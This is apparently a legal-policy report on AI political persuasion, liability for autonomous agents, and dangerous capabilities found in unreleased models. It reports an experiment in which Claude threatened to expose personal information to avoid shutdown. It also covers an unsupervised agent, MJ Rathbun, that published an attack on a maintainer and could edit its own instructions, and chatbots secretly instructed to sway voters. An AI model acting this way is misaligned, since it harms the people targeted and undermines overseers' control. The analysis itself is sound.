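Digital-safety laws list harms that nearly everyone considers bad, such as encouraging suicide. None of them lists arguing for a candidate, and a democracy could hardly add it. Yet in experiments, chatbots have changed political views more than campaign advertising usually does, mainly by supplying many facts.

### How chatbots change minds

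The 12-point shift in the third test case comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group.

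Each model followed one of eight persuasion strategies, chosen at random. An instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques that human campaigners use, such as recasting an argument in the listener's moral terms, did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point, which is surprising because much of the worry about AI and elections is about personal targeting.

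A model's training affected its persuasiveness more than its size did. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, slightly more than the gain the researchers predicted from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The researchers trained a separate model to predict which of several draft replies would shift a person's opinion most, then sent that reply. This made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

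Fact-checking showed that 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The newer GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right when told to use facts and 78% when given other strategies. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

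The study gives little support to the idea that chatbots persuade by lying. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. False claims also had no detectable extra effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. David Rand, a senior author, suspects that a chatbot pushed to produce more facts eventually runs out of true ones. If so, a company that removed every falsehood might keep most of the persuasive effect on any subject with plenty of true material, so a chatbot that persuades using only true claims is a realistic case.

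*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a later set of experiments comparing AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes, but the AI still moved opinion 4.6 points more than they did. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were accurate.

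Talking to the AI also increased donations. Participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p, and the AI raised it by 21p.

### From an experiment to an election

Two months before the 2024 US election, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and measured the change in their support for the candidates (*Nature*, December 2025). Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles in 2025 moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The American effect may have been smaller because most voters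 had already made up their minds about Trump.

The Canadian effect also depended on facts. It fell by more than half when the researchers took factual information away from the chatbot, according to the broadcaster Polskie Radio. For comparison, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the realistic effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of vote choice.

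Much of the effect fades within months. About a third of the effect Lin measured in the United States remained after a month, and in Hackenburg's 2025 study the share was 36% to 42%. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect on opinion fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. A conversation in the last week of a campaign should therefore matter much more than one several months earlier.

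All these studies arranged for people to have a political conversation, which they may never start in ordinary life. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general-purpose assistant, let 3,160 American registered voters get used to it for four weeks, then divided them into three groups. In one group, the assistant had secret instructions to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

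Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinion about a tenth as much as the single open conversation. On a hypothetical ballot question, the open conversation shifted 21 voters in every 100, while the secret instructions shifted about one, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy, the assistant raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the secret-persuasion group never encountered the topic. Those who did usually got a passing mention, which was much less persuasive than a full discussion. The group also rated the assistant as more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

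This is the best evidence so far about everyday use, and it is reassuring about one type of manipulation. But the researchers changed only the assistant's instructions, whereas a company could also train its model to persuade. Few Americans have firm views on the subject they chose, which probably made persuasion easier than in a presidential race. Participants also knew they were in a study.

The effect on an election depends on how persuasive such conversations are and how many people have them. Company figures cited by Velez and colleagues show that in late September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. But suppose one voter in twenty had an openly persuasive conversation that moved votes as much as in the basic-income experiment. If every chatbot argued for the same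 side, the result would shift by about one percentage point, enough to decide a close race. Chatbots arguing for opposite sides could cancel each other out. None of these studies shows that chatbots have changed the result of a real election.

### Why content rules miss the truthful persuader

The voter in the third test case changes her vote after hearing only true statements from a chatbot. Deepfake laws don't apply because nothing is faked. Disinformation laws require a falsehood. Britain's false communications offence, for example, covers only information the sender knows is false. Rules on illegal content don't apply because arguing for a lawful candidate is not a crime. Most duties on platforms don't apply because nobody else sees the conversation.

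This is often the right outcome. If a voter asks a chatbot how two parties would change her taxes and switches sides after an accurate answer, the chatbot has helped her.

It is more worrying if somebody has secretly decided which true things a voter will hear. Suppose the company has instructed its chatbot to favour one candidate, so it brings up all of that candidate's successes and all of the opponent's failures. Every sentence is still accurate, but as Rand told Waldron, accurate claims can "mislead by omission". A company can give such an instruction in minutes. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. People noticed at once because the insertions were clumsy. A careful instruction would be harder to spot, and the content rules would miss it for the same reasons.

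### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a general ban on manipulation by AI. It carries the same maximum fine as the EU's ban on nudification tools. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which do not bind the courts, divide the ban into four conditions. A regulator must establish all four and a plausible causal link between them.

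The act required is placing an AI system on the EU market, putting it into service or using it. Any chatbot available to European voters meets this condition.

The ban applies only if the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. An honest answer to a question about tax uses none of them. A chatbot secretly instructed to favour one option is a harder case. Drawing on consumer law, the Commission notes that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a decision. It also describes lawful persuasion as open about the system's objectives, and this chatbot's instruction is hidden. The ban also covers systems that learned manipulative techniques during training, so nobody has to intend the manipulation.

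*The distorted decision.* The technique must have the aim or effect of "appreciably impairing" a person's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead her to a choice she would not otherwise have made. The voter did change her choice, but the Commission requires a substantial impairment, and the company would point out that she now knows more true facts about the election. A regulator could answer that the Commission describes an informed decision as one that includes understanding how the AI system might affect one's behaviour, and that the voter could not understand this without knowing about the instruction. The company might then cite the tiny effect that Velez and colleagues measured as evidence that its influence was minor.

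The distorted behaviour must cause significant harm to someone, or be reasonably likely to. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm as the main types, and says that damage to society may compound them. A changed vote doesn't fit any of these types. The guidelines name elections as a sensitive context in which false output could have serious consequences, and a regulator might argue that the electorate is a "group of persons". But the Commission wants the bans read narrowly because the fines are so high. A regulator who called the election of a lawful candidate a harm would also, in effect, be telling voters that they had chosen badly.

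Article 5(1)(a) probably does not cover the truthful persuader, even with the secret instruction, because of the harm condition. It fits the companion chatbot better, since the Commission counts psychological harm and gives emotional dependence as an example.

### Election duties, foreign interference and disclosure

The EU's Digital Services Act can apply even when no identifiable person is harmed. Under Article 34, very large platforms and search engines must assess any negative effects of their services on "civic discourse and electoral processes", whether or not anyone has broken the law or stated a falsehood. They must also take reasonable steps to reduce the risks. In December 2024, after Romania annulled the first round of its presidential election, the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over its handling of election risks, including manipulation of its recommendation system.

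Once the duty applies to ChatGPT, a secret instruction to favour a candidate would be an obvious risk to an election, and so would an unintended slant that OpenAI had not noticed. The duty is a better basis for action than Article 5 because it concerns the service's effect across millions of conversations, so nobody has to decide whether one voter was harmed. But it doesn't bind smaller chatbots, and it may not cover ChatGPT conversations without search.

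British law can punish someone for persuading with true statements if a foreign state is involved. The offence of foreign interference, in section 13 of the National Security Act 2023, has three conditions. The person must engage in prohibited conduct, which includes coercion and misrepresentation. They must act for a foreign power or intend to benefit one, and know or ought to know this. They must also intend an effect, such as interfering with how people take part in British political processes, or be reckless about causing it. The maximum sentence is 14 years.

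For the offence of foreign interference, Parliament defined misrepresentation to include lying about one's identity or purpose, and presenting information misleadingly even if some or all of it is true. If a foreign government secretly paid a company to bias its chatbot's answers, prosecutors could argue that the company had misrepresented the chatbot's purpose. If a British billionaire acting alone had the company do the same thing, it would not be foreign interference. Foreign interference is also a priority offence under the Online Safety Act, but this adds little here because the Act's main safety duties probably don't cover a chatbot's private replies.

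Rules against passing a chatbot off as a person don't help a voter who already knows she is talking to AI. These rules include the EU's Article 50 and California's 2018 bot law, which makes it unlawful to use a bot to influence a vote while intentionally misleading people about its artificial identity and deceiving them about the content. Knowing doesn't seem to protect her much either. Participants in Lin's experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them and still changed their views, according to Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025). Hackenburg and colleagues add that research has not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive.

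The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) addresses persuasion when developers assess a model, before any voter complains. Companies can follow its safety and security chapter to show that they comply with the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these companies must always assess four risks, including "harmful manipulation". The code's definition covers strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, including by persuasion, so it doesn't require a false statement.

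But the code may miss small models that are as persuasive as larger ones. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small model as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, and it used about 7.5 × 10²³ operations, roughly a thirteenth of that threshold. They still needed a large model, because the persuasion training relied on a version of GPT-4o to choose the best replies. But anyone who repeated the process could run the resulting model without signing the code.

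### The American free-speech limit

In July 2024, Christopher Kohls posted a parody campaign video in which a cloned voice of Kamala Harris called herself a "diversity hire". Elon Musk shared it, and two months later California enacted two laws on election deepfakes, which Kohls challenged in court. AB 2839 restricted the distribution of materially deceptive content about candidates and elections, mainly in the 120 days before a vote. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label such content.

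John Mendez, a federal judge in Sacramento, blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. He held that it restricted speech because of its content, which American courts allow only if a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. He accepted that California had a compelling interest in fair elections, but found that the law covered far more than defamation or fraud and that the state could have used less restrictive means, such as encouraging people to answer false content with true information. The law also required parodies to carry a label so large that it would have filled Kohls's entire screen. AB 2655 failed because it conflicted with Section 230.

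If a state can't ban a convincing fake of a candidate, it is hard to see how it could ban accurate statements about her. The First Amendment protects political argument more strongly than almost any other speech, and it protects the listener's right to hear it. However, Kohls was a person expressing an opinion, and American courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Even if the output isn't speech, the company's decision about what its chatbot should argue might count as speech.

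European courts accept tighter limits. In *Animal Defenders International v United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights upheld Britain's ban on paid political advertising on television and radio by nine votes to eight. The ban applies to every cause, so officials don't have to judge which ones deserve to win. It also leaves campaigners free to use other media.

### Can a law regulate persuasion without regulating opinion?

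Supporters of regulation can point out that democracies already restrict how people campaign without deciding what they may believe. Democracies limit spending and make advertisers name their sponsors. Since October 2025, an EU regulation has required political advertisements to carry a label and identify who paid for them. If a party paid a chatbot company to promote its candidate, the regulation would probably apply, since it covers messages spread "by any means". It is less clear whether the regulation covers a company that biases its own chatbot's answers without being paid to do so.

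Identifying a sponsor may also work better than disclosing that a speaker is AI. Velez and colleagues cite research by Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison which found that models become less persuasive when people see them as politically biased. Telling a voter that a party paid for her chatbot's answers gives her a reason to discount them, while telling her that it is a machine only repeats what she already knows.

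Vargiu and Nai argue that regulation should also cover how companies train their models. They expect future rules to require openness about training goals and to limit political outreach. A ban on deliberately training models to change votes would be fairly easy to state, but it might miss a lot, because the newer GPT-4o was considerably more persuasive than the older one and the experiments give no indication that OpenAI aimed for this. Regulators could instead measure persuasiveness, as the researchers did, and set a limit. But a limit would also weaken good uses of persuasion, such as the conversations with AI that considerably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories across nine trials.

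Opponents of regulation object that someone has to decide when persuasion becomes distortion, and that this person will often work for a government seeking re-election. Even a neutral rule can affect the parties differently. In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. If regulators fined companies for inaccurate political claims, right-leaning campaigns would probably be affected more and would call the fines censorship. A cautious company might stop its chatbot from discussing politics, and people would lose a source of political information that is usually accurate.

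Independent audits could avoid part of this dispute. Secret persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes, so outsiders can ask it the same questions every week and check whether its answers change, as Velez and colleagues suggest. Because auditors would compare new answers with earlier ones, they would not need to agree on what counts as politically neutral. They would miss a slant that was there from the start and might miss one that appears only with particular users.

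Requiring disclosure of political sponsors and secret political instructions seems the most defensible rule, because a regulator could enforce it without deciding which opinions are correct. American courts have often upheld laws that require campaigns to name their funders, though they might treat a duty to publish a chatbot's instructions as compelled speech. The rule would still let a chatbot change a voter's mind with a good argument, but she would be entitled to know if someone had instructed it to persuade her.

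## Autonomous agents: whose act is it, and what did they intend?

A chatbot that argues for a candidate affects an election only if voters act on what they read, but an AI agent can itself place an order, send a message or break into a computer. The person who started the agent may find out only afterwards. This is awkward for criminal law, because most offences require the same person to do the act and have a guilty state of mind.

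### Why most offences need somebody who knew

In the fourth test case, an agent breaks into a stranger's computer to finish a lawful task. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits the basic hacking offence by causing a computer to do something, intending to gain access to a program or data and knowing that the access is unauthorised. The user arguably caused the break-in by starting the agent, but neither intended it nor knew about it, and the same is true of the developer. The agent's commands may show a clear plan to get in, but software is not a legal person and no court can convict it, so nobody has committed the offence.

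The mental element of an offence, such as intent, is there for good reason, since it separates a thief from someone who takes the wrong coat home by mistake. It causes no difficulty when a person orders an agent to break in, because that person is as guilty as if they had done it themselves. The law has a gap only when an agent causes harm that nobody chose.

A user who did not intend what an agent did may still become liable after finding out and failing to stop it. In *R v Miller* (1983), a man squatting in a house fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find the mattress smouldering and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had started the fire and then, knowing about it, did nothing. A prosecutor could argue the same against a user who sees that an agent is inside a stranger's network and lets it continue, although courts would have to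 extend the reasoning from fires to software.

Takedown duties depend on what the platform knows, and a victim's report supplies that knowledge. Ministers' text in the UK Parliament's record of an April 2026 debate would require platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report. This duty would apply regardless of who posted the image or why, so it would work equally well whether the poster was an AI agent or a person. It would also cover other content that the platform identifies as "substantially the same", whereas the American duty extends only to identical copies. That difference matters if an agent can post a new variant every minute. For most other illegal content, however, the poster's state of mind matters under British law.

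### Section 192 and the person behind the bot

Under section 192 of the Online Safety Act, a provider assessing a bot's content must consider whether the person "who may be assumed to control" the bot had a guilty mind. If the provider knows who actually controls the bot, it must consider that person's state of mind instead. To treat the content as illegal, the provider needs reasonable grounds rather than proof, based on the information reasonably available to it, which depends partly on its size. It must also have no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence would succeed.

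This works well for spam. When two hundred accounts post the same fake investment offer, a platform can assume that whoever runs them is dishonest and remove the posts without finding out who that is.

The law works much less well if an agent posts an invented accusation about someone without being told to. Britain's false communications offence requires the sender to know that the message is false and to intend it to cause more than trivial psychological or physical harm. A platform that knows nothing about the agent might infer from a spiteful post that the agent's controller meant harm. If the controller then produces logs showing that the agent's only instruction was to repair software, the platform knows who the controller is and that this person did not intend any harm. The post is still false and online, but it no longer counts as illegal content under this offence. The rule also favours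 people who don't supervise their agents, because someone who never reads the posts can't know that they are false.

A clearer definition of control would not be enough to fix this. *Part 12 Interpretation and final provisions* defines control to identify the provider of certain services. Under that definition, anyone who makes a content-generating tool available on a service controls what it generates. If Parliament copied that rule into section 192, the platform would sometimes have to look for intention in a software company instead of a user, and would usually find none there either.

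Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, raised the problem in the March 2026 debate on chatbots. According to Parallel Parliament, he said a bot "does not intend harm, but it can be designed to cause it". He wanted ministers to promise regulations that would drop the requirement to prove human intent for AI-generated content, define control across the supply chain, and make providers share their technical blueprints with Ofcom.

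He was right about the gap, but dropping intent altogether would go too far. Without its mental elements, fraud by false representation is just a false statement, so a shop's chatbot that misquoted the refund policy would be producing illegal content. Legislators could replace intent with an objective test, as they did for harassment, which a person commits if they know *or ought to know* that their conduct amounts to it. For an agent, the test would be whether a reasonable person who set it up that way would have realised what it might do. An honest mistake about refunds would not be illegal, and leaving an agent unsupervised would no longer be a legal advantage.

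Lord Hanson gave the government's answer in procedural terms, asking for time to consult and reminding peers that they could reject the resulting regulations, according to Parallel Parliament. The power that the Lords approved that day leaves the decision about intent to ministers, whose December consultation also covers tools that act for a user. Baroness Kidron complained in the same debate that the power dealt only with "illegal" harms. If the regulations keep that limit, the mental element will often determine whether they cover an agent's harmful posts, because most of those posts are not illegal without it.

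### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026, an account named crabby-rathbun on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, proposed a minor speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the library, closed the proposal. The account replied with a link to a blog post attacking him, as Willison (2026) recounted in *12th February 2026*. The post accused Shambaugh of gatekeeping and of having "decided that AI agents aren’t welcome contributors", according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

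The account belonged to an agent called MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model operate a computer. Its operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published their statement in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on The Shamblog. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work often. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The operator said they had not ordered the attack or read it before it was published.

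The agent's instruction file described it as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions not to stand down when it was right and not to be an asshole. The file contained no instruction to attack anybody. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when the line about standing down had appeared.

Shambaugh, the victim, estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post by itself, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human pretended to be an AI. His estimates rely partly on an anonymous statement that nobody has verified. The best independent evidence is the account's activity log, which an earlier post on The Shamblog describes. The account was active day and night for 59 hours, and the attack appeared eight hours into that period. This is good evidence that software was running the account, but it doesn't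 rule out a short instruction from the operator.

The damage was limited. Shambaugh understood how such agents work and published his own account the same day. Someone who knew less about AI might have thought an obsessive stranger had written the 1,100-word denunciation. The agent later posted an apology, but its operator left it running for six days after the attack.

The American deepfake offence does not cover this attack, because its first condition is an intimate picture and the attack was text. A labelling law would have added little, since the agent already presented itself as an AI.

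The case meets several conditions of the *Online Safety Act 2023*. GitHub is a user-to-user service, and the agent's comment linking to the attack was probably user-generated content, since GitHub didn't control the bot that posted it. But the case fails on the requirement for a listed harm, because libel is no longer a crime in England. The false communications offence requires someone who knew that the claims were false. Shambaugh put the chance that a human was behind the attack at one in four, and the Act doesn't specify whether that is enough for "reasonable grounds to infer" a guilty mind. The mental test for harassment fits the case better, but harassment requires a course of conduct, and one attack with a link to it may not be enough.

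Defamation comes closest, because English law does not require an intention to defame. In *Hulton v Jones* (1910), a newspaper made up a disreputable character called Artemus Jones, and a real barrister of that name won damages. An operator who built a blog, told an agent to fill it and chose not to check the results could well count as the publisher. But a claimant must also show serious harm to their reputation, and Shambaugh's quick reply seems to have prevented such harm. Much of the post was also opinion, although he says it contained some invented facts.

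American defamation law requires fault. A private individual generally has to show at least carelessness, which looks provable against the owner of an unsupervised agent. A public figure must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it, and an owner who never read the statement had no doubts about it. Politicians and celebrities may therefore find it harder to win against such an owner than against a newspaper.

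A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach, causation and a type of damage that the law compensates. It was arguably careless to give an agent a public blog and a combative character and then tell it not to ask before replying. The claim would probably still fail on damage, because negligence mostly compensates physical injury and property damage, and only rarely reputational harm or distress. Shambaugh would have had a much better case if the agent had wiped his hard drive.

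### What agents post and what agents do

Platforms have rules and staff for removing content such as the attack on Shambaugh, and they can treat an agent's post much as they treat a person's. An agent's purchases, intrusions and private messages mostly fall outside those rules, so other areas of law have to cover them.

Contract law has long covered purchases made by autonomous agents. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, provides that "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person was aware of what they did. Whoever put the agent in charge then usually bears any losses. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish while running a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's offices. The fish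 order was genuine, so the seller had no reason to care that an AI had placed it.

The main American statute on intrusions is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. Amazon used it against Perplexity, whose AI browser can shop for its users, and won a preliminary injunction. According to Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, a standard is emerging from that case under which an agent needs permission from both the user and the platform. An agent could then be trespassing in a customer's account even with the customer's permission. Intention was easy to show because Perplexity knew where it was sending its agents. In the fourth test case, nobody knew where the agent would go, so the same statute might stop a harmless shopping agent but fail to hold liable the owner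 of an agent that broke into a hospital.

Private messages may be the hardest case. In an Anthropic experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues describe, Claude had access to a simulated company's emails and found that managers planned to shut it down. It threatened to reveal unrelated personal information from the emails unless they cancelled the plan. Outside the laboratory, such a threat would probably arrive by email, and the Online Safety Act exempts services that only carry email, so the recipient would have no platform to complain to. Blackmail is a serious crime, but a person must make the demand, so the recipient would have no offender to report unless somebody had ordered the threat.

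### Who could be bound

In the March debate, Lord Davies of Gower, speaking for the Conservatives, asked who would go to prison under Kidron's proposed chatbot offences: the engineer, the employee who pressed "publish", the managers, the investors or the chief executive. He also asked whether Apple would be liable for listing the app. With agents, the user is another candidate for liability, because the user gives the agent tasks and accounts.

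| Who | What they control | Main obstacle to holding them responsible |
|---|---|---|
| User | The task, the accounts and whether anyone checks the work | May be anonymous, poor or unaware of the danger |
| Deployer (a business that runs the agent for others) | Permissions, approval steps and logs | May not know how the model behaves |
| Model developer | Training, testing and refusals | Often cannot see the task or the tools |
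| Platform | Access to its own service | Sees only what happens there |

The same person deployed and used the agent MJ Rathbun. By their own account, they switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything the agent did. A rule that relied on developers to watch for misuse would have had little chance of working.

Courts may also be slow to hold developers liable for their systems' false statements. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because he had not shown that the company was negligent. The journalist quickly realised that the claim was false, so the case is a weak guide to cases where an agent publishes a false claim to the public.

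The person who chooses an agent's permissions should usually answer for everyday carelessness, because a simple approval step before publication would have stopped the attack on Shambaugh. Developers are better placed to deal with behaviour that appears in every product using the model. But as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, a developer can't anticipate every risk that appears only once someone connects the model to particular tools.

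### Does the EU AI Act leave agents out?

The AI Act doesn't define "agent", and EU legislators drafted it before agents were in wide use. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned in November 2025 that the Act's definition of an AI system might not capture an agent's autonomous actions, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*.

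The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system is broad enough to cover agents. It describes a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as "decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that an agent meets every element of this definition. For example, an agent's decision to send a payment influences a virtual environment. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* also treats the existing definitions as sufficient, although the Commission calls its thinking preliminary.

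Few duties apply to all AI systems. The strictest apply to "high-risk" systems, meaning safety components of regulated products, and systems intended for use in one of eight areas, such as education or justice. An agent that repairs charting software is not high-risk, but a general assistant might be. Under draft Commission guidelines from May 2026, which Gardhouse and colleagues discuss, a general-purpose system is high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes the high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the rest of the material shows that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. The high-risk duties begin in December 2027 at the earliest.

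They also suit agents poorly. High-risk systems must be accurate, for example, but an agent that allocates scarce housing aid has to weigh efficiency against fairness and local priorities, and no single answer is correct. *Mind The Gap* (2026) goes too far when it calls the Act's reliance on a fixed "intended purpose" its foundational flaw, on the grounds that agents make up their own steps and developers can't foresee them. Even without predicting which maintainer an agent will insult, a developer can foresee that an agent with a blog and no editor may publish something false. Negligence law has long required people to foresee the kind of harm, not each step that leads to it.

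The EU's rules for the underlying models fit agents better. The Commission can consider autonomy and tool use when it decides whether a model poses systemic risk. Developers who follow the EU's code of practice must test models that pose this risk both on single questions and as working agents, and must always assess certain risks, including loss of control.

None of this would have helped Shambaugh much. The operator, who described the agent as a social experiment, was probably using it for personal purposes and so was not a "deployer" under the Act. The Act also doesn't compensate victims. The EU's new product liability rules provide compensation without proof of fault, and they cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But only individuals can claim, and only for losses such as injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property or destroyed personal data.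 The rules don't cover damage to reputation, and they exempt free open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

### California's bar on blaming the machine

California's AB 316 bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". The law has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Baker Botts, and is codified at California Civil Code section 1714.46 (Public.Law).

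California's AB 316, which bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, was a precaution. No defendant had won with that argument, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). Its main example of an attempt came from Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", but a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

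AB 316 changes less than its wording suggests. It expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, which business groups had feared it would exclude, and claimants still have to prove every part of their case. A defendant may not argue that the agent acted by itself but may argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do, and a jury would hear much the same account either way. MJ Rathbun's operator could have made a fair case for unforeseeability in February 2026. Anyone who sets up a similar agent now will find that harder, because the incident became widely known. The Act applies only to civil claims, so it does not address the missing mental element in criminal cases.

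### Whether ordinary law is enough

Some lawyers think agents need little new law. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential American summary of the law on people who act for others, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. If the program malfunctions unexpectedly, the user is in the same position as the owner of any other faulty instrument. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in a 2024 essay that Gardhouse and colleagues cite, call AI programs "risky agents without intentions". They argue for judging the people who make and use these programs by objective standards, so that liability doesn't depend on whether a program intended anything. The Air Canada case supports the view that little new law is needed, since the tribunal reached a sensible result without an AI statute.

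But treating agents as instruments could leave some victims worse off. If an employee carelessly injures someone while working, the company pays even if it chose and supervised the employee well. That rule applies only when the employee has committed a wrong, which software can't do. Someone harmed by a careful company's agent could therefore lose a case she would have won if a person had done the same job. Legislators could fix this by making businesses liable for their agents as they are for their employees, though companies would object that they can't train or discipline a model they rent.

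Ordinary law also needs a defendant who can be identified. Shambaugh wants rules requiring AI agents to be identifiable as AI and traceable to their owners, with platforms enforcing both requirements. Pattison and colleagues likewise propose that agents declare their purpose and who authorised them, but mainly so that websites stop blocking legitimate ones. The attack on Shambaugh suggests that the link to an owner matters more than the label, since MJ Rathbun was plainly an AI but nobody could tell whose it was. A platform could hold the owner's details and release them only on a court's order, much as a number plate identifies a driver to the police but not to other motorists. This would protect some anonymous speech but do little against fraudsters, because an agent using an ordinary browser is hard to distinguish from a person.

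Other proposals concern loyalty. A human agent, such as a lawyer or an estate agent, must put the client's interests first, and Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed a similar duty in 2021 for companies that hold people's data. Applied to AI, it would stop a shopping agent from steering its user towards whichever shop pays the developer a commission. But the duty would protect only the user. MJ Rathbun was pursuing its operator's project when it harmed Shambaugh, a stranger to whom it would have owed no loyalty. Strangers have to rely on tort law, and Shambaugh still doesn't know whom he would sue.

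## Dangerous capabilities that never appear as online content

Deepfake and digital-safety laws apply once someone has made or posted an image, or once a service has users who may encounter harmful content. A model can become dangerous well before then. While engineers are still training or testing it, it may turn out to be good at breaking into hospital systems or explaining how to grow a pathogen. Its developer may already be using it to write code, and someone may steal it. None of this requires a public service or a post, and there may be nobody in a position to complain.

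The Hugging Face breach happened at this stage, during a test that a regulator of online services would have had no reason to monitor. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI later reported that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

In the fifth test case, an unreleased model finds serious weaknesses in security systems that banks, hospitals and governments rely on. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) described a very similar case on 5 December, in which researchers at each company had independently discovered weaknesses in cryptographic methods now used online while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are mathematical, so a software update that keeps the same algorithm can't remove them. Organisations have to move to different algorithms, such as the post-quantum standards published by NIST, the American standards agency. Both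 companies had expected their own move to take several years, but now plan to finish it in the first half of 2027.

Outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are, because the companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the US government described the threat in two ways on 2 December. Three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, found no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to the systems that keep sensitive information secret. Both could be right, because a weakness that poses no immediate threat may still expose information that must stay secret for ten years.

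This case meets almost none of the conditions for applying the laws covered so far. Deepfake laws don't apply because there is no picture of anyone. Digital-safety laws regulate services, and an unreleased model isn't one. OpenAI does run a regulated service, ChatGPT, but its duties for that service don't cover what its researchers discover with another model. Nobody posted or hosted the method, and no digital-safety law lists weak encryption as a harm. The researchers also had no guilty intent, since they were looking for weaknesses so that others could fix them. Only the link to a country is easy to establish, because both companies have their headquarters in California.

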